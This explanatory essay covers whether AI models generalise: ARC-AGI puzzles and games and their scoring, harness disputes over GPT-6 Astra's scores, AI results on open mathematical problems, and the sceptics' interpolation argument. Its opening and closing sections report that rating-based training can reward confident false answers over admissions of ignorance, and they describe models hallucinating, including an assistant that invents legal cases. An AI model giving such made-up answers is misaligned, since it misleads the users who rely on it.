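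The researchers had also wondered whether people would trust a system's answers more if it sometimes refused to answer. Participants rated such a system's answers as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused.

The experiment probably makes refusals look worse than they would be in practice. The questions all had answers, many of the refusals were a single sentence with no explanation, and a false answer had no consequences for the participants. A lawyer who could be penalized for relying on a false answer might rank the responses differently. Still, developers who train models on users' ratings could end up rewarding false answers over admissions of ignorance, even when users can tell the answers are less accurate.

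## Unfamiliar games and unsolved mathematics

Most questions that people ask a chatbot have an answer written down somewhere. To test whether a model can answer correctly when no text contains the answer, researchers can invent a puzzle and keep it secret, or pose a problem that nobody has solved. The model can't answer either from memory alone, although it may still use a known method.

### Grid puzzles

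In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet released a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has a few examples, typically three, in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, but the rules draw only on ideas that children have by about the age of four, such as objects and simple counting. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried a secret set of the puzzles scored 97% and 98%. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but requires more steps, and a typical puzzle takes people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds.

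Models that answered directly did badly on ARC-AGI-1 for years, even as developers made them much larger. Language models made their first big gains with OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, according to OpenAI.

By then the puzzles may no longer have been so unfamiliar to the models. The prompts give colours as numbers and do not name the test. Yet Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, as they are in ARC puzzles, so its training data very probably included some. The organisers also suspect that some models have trained on huge numbers of machine-made puzzles. If so, a secret puzzle would rarely differ much from one the model had already seen.

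Some of the puzzles can be solved without earlier training, however. CompressARC, a small network by Liao and Gu with 76,000 weights, starts from random values and trains only on the puzzle it is about to solve. It searches for the most compact description of the examples, and it solved 20% of a set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Since it never trained on other puzzles, its success must come from the examples and from a built-in preference for simple rules.

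### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs these tests, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the screen as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. On each turn the player presses one of up to five keys, clicks on a cell or undoes the last move, and the game waits until the player acts. The player learns from the prompt only that this is a game and that the goal is to win, and has to discover what the keys do, what counts as winning and how to get there. Later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

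The designers banned letters, numbers and recognisable pictures, and tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games. They also tested whether their own games were too alike. A pair probably failed if one program could solve both games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs joined together. Of the games, 25 are public. The other 110 are private, harder and deliberately different, which limits how much practice on the public games can help. The foundation bases its official scores on 55 of the private games.

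About ten members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-3 game without instructions or practice, and a game qualified only if at least two people completed it. ARC Prize therefore calls the games 100% solvable by humans, but a typical person could not complete them all. The public-game results in its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* total 342 attempts, and people completed the whole game in 145 of them (42%). All ten people who tried one game completed it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did.

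A model's score depends on how many actions it needs. For each level, the human baseline $h$ is the number of actions taken by the median player among those who completed it. (Until April 2026 it was the second-best player.) Reasoning does not count as an action. If the model needs $a$ actions, its score for the level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

If people need 10 actions to complete a level, a model that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 would score 1%. To save money, official runs stop at about five times the human baseline, so the lowest score for a completed level is about 4%. A model that beats the baseline can score slightly more than 100% on that level, which helps offset a weaker score on another.

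Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5, which add up to 15. Suppose a model matches the baseline on the first level, needs twice as many actions on the second and never completes the third. Its score for the game is

$$\frac{1 \times 100\% + 2 \times 25\%}{15} = 10\%$$

A model that completed all five levels but took twice the baseline number of actions would score 25%. A model's score is therefore much lower than the share of levels it completes, unless it plays about as efficiently as people do.

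### Mistaking new games for old ones

At launch, the best of the leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The foundation then reviewed 160 recordings of two slightly later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes what went wrong.

The models often noticed what a key did but not what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 worked out by its sixth action that one key turned a container and another poured paint. But it never concluded that it should turn the container and then pour the paint to copy a target picture.

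The models also kept mistaking the new games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted actions on rules that did not apply. They favored answers that were likely given their training data, despite contrary evidence on the screen. This resembles GPT-4's habit of replacing an improbable sentence with a common one.

A model could complete a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions, although it had wrongly inferred that a click teleported its character. The mistake did not matter because the level was easy. On the second level, which required pushing objects and matching shapes, the model kept relying on a version of the same theory and never recovered.

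### What a harness keeps

Scores rose quickly in the summer of 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and was the first leading model to complete one of the games in the foundation's own tests, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2%.

OpenAI suspected that Sol's low score had more to do with the harness, the software around the model. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders explain that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest moves too.

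Bigio and Sanders changed both settings. Their harness kept the private reasoning and used compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary instead of cutting off the beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. They estimate from the foundation's recordings that the average human tester scored 48%. The 38.3% is not comparable with the official scores, because the public games are easier.

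When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, the foundation tested it in two harnesses. The foundation's standard harness keeps only the notes a model writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. The table gives each model's best score on the private games. The figures for the newest models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

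| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The adapter mattered more for Astra than the amount of reasoning did. With the adapter and reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7%, well above its best score in the standard harness. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and an average of 51.7% fewer per level.

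*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, highlights the notes Astra wrote for itself. Astra invented a shorthand for each game, a little like algebra. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the turn, the player's position and direction, and that the player is carrying nothing. Another, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is a plan for moving two mechanisms, which Astra named after their colour numbers. Other models had written similar notes, but Astra's were more precise and compact. In them, Astra turned separate observations into rules it could use to plan several moves ahead, which Opus 4.7 had failed to do.

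### The dispute over the two scores

Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which many reports compared, come from different harnesses. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still about eight times Sol's 7.8%.

OpenAI defends its settings by saying that its products use them and its models trained with them. The foundation replies that a truly general system should manage with the standard harness, which it says gives a model all the information it needs and treats every developer's model alike. Chollet accepts different settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation now publishes both scores.

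The higher score is fair evidence about whether a model can cope with something new, because the adapter contains no information about the games. It only lets the model remember what it has worked out, as a human player would. Scores from a harness that people design around particular games are weaker evidence, because some of the insight is theirs. With one such harness, built at Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but stayed at 0% on another.

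The harness does not show how new the games were to Astra. OpenAI states that its two settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but this statement does not cover the training data. Training on thousands of similar games could have taught Astra how such games tend to work, though it would still have had to discover the rules of each private game by playing.

The foundation said at launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, and it maintained this after Astra's result. The games have fixed rules, a clear goal and a small screen, while much of the real world is open-ended. Success in these games also may not carry over to longer ones. The research group Epoch AI had models play the complex board game *Earthborne Rangers* 10 or 30 times in a row, with the rulebook and their own notes. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro barely improved and stayed far below an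 expert's score. However, those models predate the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores, so the newest ones might do better.

### Three results in mathematics

Every ARC game has a designer who knows how to win it, but nobody knows the answer to an open problem in mathematics, so the answer can't have leaked into the training data.

One of Astra's results concerns prime numbers that lie close together. For more than a decade, the best result was that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 246. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this bound to 240, and OpenAI reports that Astra helped lower it to 186.

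The established method for such results is to add a pattern of numbers, such as 0, 2 and 6, to one starting number after another. Adding this pattern to 11 gives 11, 13 and 17. The pattern 0, 2 and 4 is unusable because one of the three resulting numbers is always divisible by 3. If a usable pattern has enough numbers, mathematicians can prove that infinitely many starting numbers produce at least two primes. Those primes can't be further apart than the pattern's smallest and largest numbers.

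The three bounds, 246, 240 and 186, are exactly the widths of the narrowest usable patterns of 50, 49 and 40 numbers. This suggests that the new proof kept the established method but sharpened its estimates, so that 40 numbers are enough. It was still a big improvement, removing nine more numbers from the pattern after Stadlmann's result had removed one.

Another of Astra's results concerns unusually large gaps between primes. There is no limit to how long these gaps can be. For example, 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 is 120, so 122, 123, 124 and 125 are divisible by 2, 3, 4 and 5 in turn, and a longer product gives a longer run of non-primes. It is harder to determine how large the gaps must become among primes up to a given size. OpenAI reports that Astra again improved an existing bound, this time by improving a term that mathematicians had left unchanged for more than 80 years.

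In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. It concerns the function

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

after a standard extension to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, every $s$ at which the function is zero has a real part of exactly ½. It follows that the number of primes up to $x$ never strays from a standard estimate by much more than the square root of $x$.

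The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A Lean proof is a poor guide to how original its ideas are, because it does not distinguish new steps from well-known ones. Its length is also a poor guide, since more than 99% of the original lines turned out to be unnecessary. Anthropic later used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026).

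### Successes and failed attempts

AI systems resolved other open problems around the same time. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* recounts that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model refuted Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among a given number of points can be exactly one unit apart. Three years earlier, leading models had struggled with arithmetic. Soon after the OpenAI result, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus settled nine more of Erdős's problems and wrote its proofs in Lean. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* reports that two other conjectures turned out to be false in late July: the 30-year-old Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture, about flows through networks, and the 153-year-old Maxwell conjecture, about points where the forces from several electric charges cancel out.

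AI has produced proofs as well as counterexamples, although counterexamples can be easier to search for. The unit distance, Dinitz–Garg–Goemans and Maxwell conjectures all turned out to be false, but Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and both of Astra's results on prime gaps are proofs.

Companies seldom report failed attempts, so known successes do not show how often models fail. In August 2026 Understanding AI guessed that OpenAI had solved at most 1–5% of the conjectures it had tried. It also noted that OpenAI's attempts at the Millennium problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, had failed. One of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was solved three months later, so such estimates go out of date quickly.

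A fixed list of problems gives a clearer success rate. According to Understanding AI, by August 2026 AI systems had solved three of the 50 open problems on a list compiled by Epoch AI, and those three were mostly less interesting ones. That count predates the autumn's results.

### Search with automatic checking

A model does not have to be reliable to solve a problem if something else can recognise a correct answer. Suppose each attempt independently has a chance $q$ of succeeding. The chance that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds is

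$$1 - (1-q)^N$$

If $q$ is 0.1%, a single attempt almost always fails, but the chance of at least one success is 63% in 1,000 attempts and 99.3% in 5,000. Without a way to check the proofs, those 5,000 attempts would be nearly useless, because the few correct proofs would be hidden among thousands of plausible false ones.

Many problems are far easier to check than to solve. Epoch AI chose the problems on its list, *FrontierMath*, so that a program can test any proposed solution. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square table of 668 rows and columns filled with 1 and −1, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A computer can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly. But there are $2^{446{,}224}$ ways to fill the table, far too many to try one by one, so a solver needs good ideas about where to look.

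Most theorems have no such simple test, because the answer is an argument rather than an object. Lean can check these arguments. It rejects any proof that contains an error, and a model can use the error message to try again. People then only need to check that the formal statement, which is much shorter than the proof, expresses the intended theorem. This lets models keep producing new statements without passing on the false ones. Das and Srivastava suggested something similar when they proposed feedback on correctness as a remedy for hallucination.

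Good guesses keep the search affordable. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that an internal version of Astra had produced ten results on long-standing problems, and put the cost of the tokens needed to find them at roughly $2,000. Testing Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games cost about ten times as much. The $2,000 apparently excludes the problems Astra failed to solve, but it is still too little to pay for a blind search.

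In January 2026, before most of these results, Chollet and colleagues wrote that reasoning models work reliably when the training data covers the subject well and the answer can be verified. Mathematics meets both conditions unusually well because it has centuries of published work and computers can check its proofs.

### New answers and new methods

A model that solves a problem listed as unsolved may be repeating a forgotten paper. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps an online list of problems posed by Erdős. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved", but Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that people had solved some of them years before the list was updated. A forgotten proof of the Riemann hypothesis is hardly possible, since any proof would have been famous.

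A new answer can come from a known method. Bloom suspected that techniques Erdős never knew could settle many of the obscure problems on his list, and the result on primes that lie close together seems to have come from improving an existing technique. These correct answers go beyond recall because no training text contained them. Whether they also go beyond recombining known ideas depends on the individual proof, and the same question arises for most human mathematics.

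Inventing a method is harder when checking it is slow. Suppose a model has to find a better way to train other models. Each trial takes time and money, and a small gain may be due to chance, so the model can't test thousands of ideas and keep the one that works.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, let models including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do AI research on their own without internet access. The models differed widely in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how well they interpreted noisy results. None produced a fundamentally new method, and the best solutions used techniques similar to those in published work. Yet OpenAI credits Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, so solving a famous problem does not guarantee new methods elsewhere.

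The ARC Prize Foundation plans to test invention in ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, with tasks that require forming new ideas as well as applying known ones.

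## Whether interpolation from training data can yield general intelligence

Sceptics doubt that success at games and mathematics adds up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means the ability to deal with almost any task that people can. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Neural networks interpolate. They blend cases close to those in their training data and become unreliable far from them.
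2. General intelligence requires extrapolation, because the world keeps producing situations unlike any earlier one.
3. Therefore, more data and larger models will not produce general intelligence. They widen the area a model covers without changing how it works.

### Marcus and rules with variables

*The Algebraic Mind* (Marcus, 2003), first published in 2001, made an early and precise case for the first premise. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that people use rules that relate variables. For example, people form "walking" by adding "-ing" to the stem "walk", and the same rule works for a newly invented verb. Marcus concludes that multilayer perceptrons, the standard networks of the time, are not an adequate basis for cognition.

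In his best-known example, from 1998, a network must learn to copy binary numbers of five digits. It trains on the even numbers from 0 to 30, which all end in 0, and then has to copy odd numbers, which end in 1. People would usually copy 11111 correctly, but a simple network tends to answer 11110. After each training example, the weight $w_i$ from input digit $x_i$ to an output digit changes by

$$\Delta w_i = -\eta\,(o-y)\,x_i$$

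where $o$ is the network's output, $y$ is the correct digit and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The fifth input digit is always 0 in training, so its weights never change. Training also pushes the fifth output towards 0 every time. What the network learns about copying the other four digits doesn't help, because each output digit has its own weights.

Other designs avoid this problem. Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, found that convolutional networks could learn to copy features that were absent from the training data. These networks apply the same weights at every position, so a rule learned on four digits also works on the fifth. Transformers share weights across positions too. How the input is encoded also matters, according to *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021). Someone who has learned that only doubled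 letters make a valid word will accept YY and reject YZ, even if both letters are new. A network may fail to tell YY from YZ if nothing in its input relates the new letters to the old ones.

The copying test is also less decisive than it looks, because the even numbers used for training fit two rules equally well: copy all five digits, or copy the first four and write 0. People prefer the first rule, and a network needs a similar preference, from its design or earlier training, to pass the test.

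Marcus' remedy, in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), was to combine neural networks with programs that manipulate symbols, since a procedure defined over variables automatically covers every case. In December 2025 he still thought language models would probably never deliver what developers had promised, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025).

Marcus (2026) writes in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, a post he calls very tentative, that GPT-6 Astra's shorthand notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games impressed him. He finds it "vindicating" that an OpenAI model explicitly builds symbolic world models. A world model describes how a situation works, so one can use it to predict what an action will do. He doesn't accept the games as proof of AGI. He thinks the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

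Marcus was arguably right that symbols matter. But in an exchange about GPT-3 quoted in Scott Alexander's blog post *Somewhat contra Marcus on AI scaling*, Marcus saw no reason to think that newer models were overcoming their lack of world models. ARC Prize says Astra made up its shorthand while playing, rather than getting it from its developers. It is unknown whether larger scale produced this ability. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, but that other models also played a significant part in supervising its training.

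### Chollet and the efficiency of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill, because a system with unlimited experience could become skilled at any number of tasks and still generalise poorly. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors (what it starts with), its experience, and how hard it is to generalise from that experience to the tasks. If two players with the same priors reach the same standard at a new game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, they are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent by this definition.

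Chollet's view of the models has changed with the evidence. In December 2024 he wrote that OpenAI's o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way never before seen in GPT models (quoted in Willison, 2024). A year later, Chollet (2025) wrote in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". The two statements are compatible because o3 added training in reasoning to pretraining.

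In spring 2026, when the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. GPT-6 Astra made that improvement within months. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet then brought his forecast for AGI forward, saying that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted. Once a leading model understood how a game worked, it also generally played about as efficiently as a person, whereas Chollet and his colleagues had expected models to need many more actions than people even after learning to win.

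Chollet has long favoured combining deep learning with program synthesis, the search for a program that reproduces the examples. Astra did something similar when the foundation let it run code. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program for finding its way, then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols moved. Another program compared the predictions with what happened on the screen. This fits Chollet's idea of what was missing, although a language model wrote the programs.

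### LeCun and the limits of text

Yann LeCun, who left Meta to co-found AMI Labs, also rejects the idea that language models will reach human-level intelligence, calling it "complete BS" in a talk reported by Brown University (2026). He gives a different reason, arguing that systems trained to predict text lack an understanding of the world. He thinks AI systems should instead learn from video, sound and other noisy data to predict the consequences of actions, and then use those predictions to plan.

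His conclusion has become broader. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reports that in May 2025 he said "just scaling up" language models would not lead to human-level AI. That left open the possibility that language models with something added could reach it. In 2026, an interviewer whose firm invests in AMI Labs asked him whether today's models would reach human-level AI at all, and he replied "Absolutely no", according to Gamble's *AI for the Real World*.

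LeCun also argues in Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs* that a language model performs only a fixed number of computations for each output. This is a serious limit for a model that must answer immediately, but much less so for a reasoning model, which can run the network 10,000 times by writing 10,000 tokens before it answers.

LeCun's argument about the physical world is harder to assess from games and mathematics. At the RAISE Summit in 2026, before Astra's release, he granted that language models could pass the bar exam and write code but called them "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as industrial video, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). Only tests on such signals can show whether he is right. He also has a financial interest in the answer, since AMI Labs has raised more than $1 billion to build the alternative.

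### Interpolation as a matter of geometry

The first premise can't be tested without a definition of interpolation. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) uses the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the training examples. For two points it is the line between them, and for three it is a triangle. A new point $x$ lies in the hull if it is a weighted average of training points $x_i$:

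$$x = \sum_i \lambda_i x_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

A prediction for a point inside the hull is interpolation, and one for a point outside is extrapolation.

By this definition, models extrapolate nearly all the time. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that this happens in almost any dataset with more than about 100 dimensions, where each dimension is one of the numbers that describe an example. A new point must be outside the hull if any one of its numbers is higher or lower than in every training example. With 1,000 training examples, the chance of this is 2 in 1,001 for one number. But if each example has 1,000 independent numbers, the chance that at least one of them falls outside the range seen in training is 86%.

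More data helps surprisingly little. For points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, a theorem that Balestriero and colleagues cite puts the number of training examples needed at about

$$N \approx \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

With far fewer examples, a new point is almost certainly outside the hull. The formula is exact only as $d$ grows without limit, but it gives rough estimates of about 11 trillion examples for 100 dimensions and about $6\times10^{27}$ for 200. A colour photograph of just 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions.

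Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in the 512 numbers that a trained network computes from an image. When they used 10 of these numbers, 90% of new ImageNet photographs fell inside the convex hull of the training photographs. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. They conclude that current models extrapolate, and often do so very well.

This refutes the first premise only under a definition that a sceptic can reject. A new photograph of a cat can lie outside the hull because of a few unusually bright pixels and still look much like a hundred training photographs. Balestriero and colleagues make a similar point, concluding that being inside or outside the hull is a poor guide to performance and calling for better definitions. LeCun helped to undermine the usual first premise but still holds the sceptical conclusion, which he supports in other ways.

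### Interpolation in a learned representation

The natural reply is that a network interpolates in its own representation of the data rather than among pixels. A house halfway along a road that curves around a lake lies between the houses at either end, although it is far from the straight line between them. Similarly, an image can fall outside the convex hull, which is defined by straight lines between training examples, and still lie between those examples on a curve the network may have learned.

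Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, tested this on small networks that classify photographs and handwritten digits. He compressed the 128 numbers in each network's last hidden layer to between 2 and 16, and found that eight, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the network's classification accuracy. In that smaller space, most test images lay inside the hull of the training images.

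When Bonnasse-Gahot kept 16 numbers, only about half the test images were inside, and being inside was an unreliable guide to whether the network classified an image correctly. Distance to the nearest training image was a better guide, with closer images more likely to be classified correctly. He concludes that such networks do interpolate, in a sense close to what Chollet calls local generalisation.

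However, compression can make data look like interpolation when it isn't. Balestriero and colleagues took the corners of a cube in eight dimensions, each of which lies outside the hull of all the others. Eight popular methods for drawing such data in two dimensions all lost this information and made the corners look much more like cases of interpolation. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check is a partial safeguard, because it ensures that the compressed version keeps what the network needs to classify ordinary images, but not that it keeps whatever made an image unusual. His test images also came from the same source as his training images, so the experiment is weak evidence about how language models handle truly unfamiliar questions.

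A deeper problem with appealing to learned representations is that no result can count against the claim that networks interpolate if researchers can choose the representation after seeing the result. When a network classifies a new image correctly, its last layer has usually grouped that image with training images of the same class. One could therefore call every success interpolation and attribute every failure to a lack of nearby data.

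The claim is testable only if one first fixes the representation and the measure of distance, then predicts that accuracy will fall as distance from the training data grows. For example, the chess model of Mészáros and colleagues never saw positions with three queens in training. Handling them counts as extrapolation if one compares whole positions, but as interpolation if one compares single pieces. The failures in DataAlchemy were on combinations that looked much closer to the training data than these positions did.

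A sceptic can keep the first premise by stretching "interpolation" to include applying a familiar rule in a new setting. But the second premise then becomes much harder to defend, because it is true only if general intelligence requires more than that.

### What else general intelligence might require

Much human discovery also comes from recombining what people already know. Charles Darwin combined the practical knowledge of animal breeders with Thomas Malthus's argument that populations outgrow their food supply. A thousand known techniques can form about 166 million groups of three, most of which nobody will have tried. A system that could only recombine existing knowledge might therefore still have a great deal to discover.

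Sceptics can answer that somebody had to invent the thousand techniques. Choosing the one useful combination among millions also takes judgement, which is easy to miss when the process is called "recombination". Astra's improved bounds on gaps between primes are evidence that models can make some of these choices well, but they do not show how much of science could proceed without new basic ideas.

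People also fail far from their experience, so perfect extrapolation is too high a standard. In ARC-AGI-3's public games, people completed the whole game in fewer than half of their attempts. But a sceptic only has to claim that people manage with much less experience. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words over 20 years. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on roughly 50,000 times as much text.

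Whether this comparison is fair depends on what counts as experience. People also learn by seeing, touching and moving, and they are born with priors from evolution. ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions a player takes in a new game, and by that measure Astra learned faster than the typical person who finished. If its training data also counts, it learned far more slowly. Chollet's definition requires adjusting for priors and experience, but it is still not easy to compare a childhood with a training run.

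Others answer the sceptics by accepting that predicting text isn't enough and pointing to what developers have added. A model that tries an action, gets the result and corrects its notes is gathering data about a situation that its training did not cover. After 20 moves in a new game, it has 20 relevant examples that it lacked at the start. A problem that began far from the training data can thus become solvable, as long as the situation provides feedback and mistakes are tolerable.

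The conclusion about scaling could therefore be correct without applying to current models. According to *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, 76% of the 475 AI experts in a survey published in March 2025 thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. Developers have since relied on much more than scale. Whether a model with reasoning, memory and tools is still a "current approach" depends partly on how the term is defined, and the survey predates the results of 2026.

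### The case that AGI has arrived

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, co-author of a leading AI textbook, argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that language models already had general intelligence. Earlier AI systems each did one kind of task, while the language models of 2023 could discuss almost any subject, work in many languages and follow instructions for tasks their developers had never planned. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared them to ENIAC, a 1940s computer that was slow and hard to program but could in principle run any kind of calculation. On this view, later systems can be far better, but the models of 2023 were already general.

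Their argument shows that models are broad, which is one reasonable meaning of "general". It doesn't refute the first premise, because a model may be broad only because its training data is. GPT-4's failures with rare cipher shifts fit that explanation. A defender of their argument could reply that doing a task badly is different from being unable to attempt it.

In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He suggested that people would look back on Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival, but left users to decide whether the model met the definition. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) treats this as a historical claim rather than a measurement. The first smartphone lacked many features of later ones, but it began the smartphone era. The comparison is helpful, but a claim like this is hard to check when it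 is made because it depends on what happens later.

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes. Astra scored 59.3% on a test of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that involves automating workflows. It still failed many tasks of the kind the definition covers, but without scores for people on the same tasks, these figures can't show whether it meets the definition.

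### Disagreements over facts and over words

ARC Prize and Brockman agree about how Astra played the games but disagree about what to call it. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. More games of the same kind could not settle the disagreement, because they would test only a few of the skills the definition covers.

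Even that definition is open to dispute. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but questions whether intelligence consists only of that. A retired mathematician who learns slowly but knows a great deal would score poorly on efficiency, yet few people would call her unintelligent. Under the Charter's definition, how a system acquired its skills would not matter as long as it did the work.

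Other disagreements are about facts, and evidence can resolve them. Marcus expects performance to be much worse where answers are hard to verify. LeCun expects systems trained mainly on text to fail at tasks involving the physical world. Chollet's foundation is preparing tests of whether models can form new ideas. All three could turn out to be wrong, and Chollet has already revised his timetable in response to results. By contrast, the claim that models "only interpolate" cannot be tested until someone specifies what counts as close to the training data.

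### Whether a general intelligence must recognise its ignorance

Astra scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 but often guessed wrong on AA-Omniscience, where its hallucination rate was 51%. If generality means breadth, the wrong guesses are a flaw in a general system. People also misremember things and overstate their confidence, and they are still considered generally intelligent.

The flaw matters more under ARC Prize's definition, because knowing when to say "I don't know" is a skill people can learn. It also matters for most paid work. An AI legal assistant that handles a thousand subjects but sometimes invents a case needs someone to check every citation, so it is less autonomous than its range would imply.

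Marcus treats this kind of reliability as part of the standard. In December 2024 he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage made a bet about ten tasks for AI, reproduced in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. In three of them, the AI must summarise a new film, write short biographies and write legal briefs without making anything up. In September 2026 Marcus believed that no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. Another task is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours. Astra did something close to this with ARC-AGI-3's games, but they are far simpler than commercial ones.

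Recognising ignorance can also be part of learning. A player that notices it doesn't know what a key does can press it and find out, but Claude Opus 4.7 mistook new games for familiar ones. Astra was evidently good at noticing and testing what it didn't know in the games, where each action produced a visible result. A closed-book question about an obscure court case provides no such feedback, so a model that quickly learns the rules of a new game can still fail to notice that it never learned which county a farm in the case was in.
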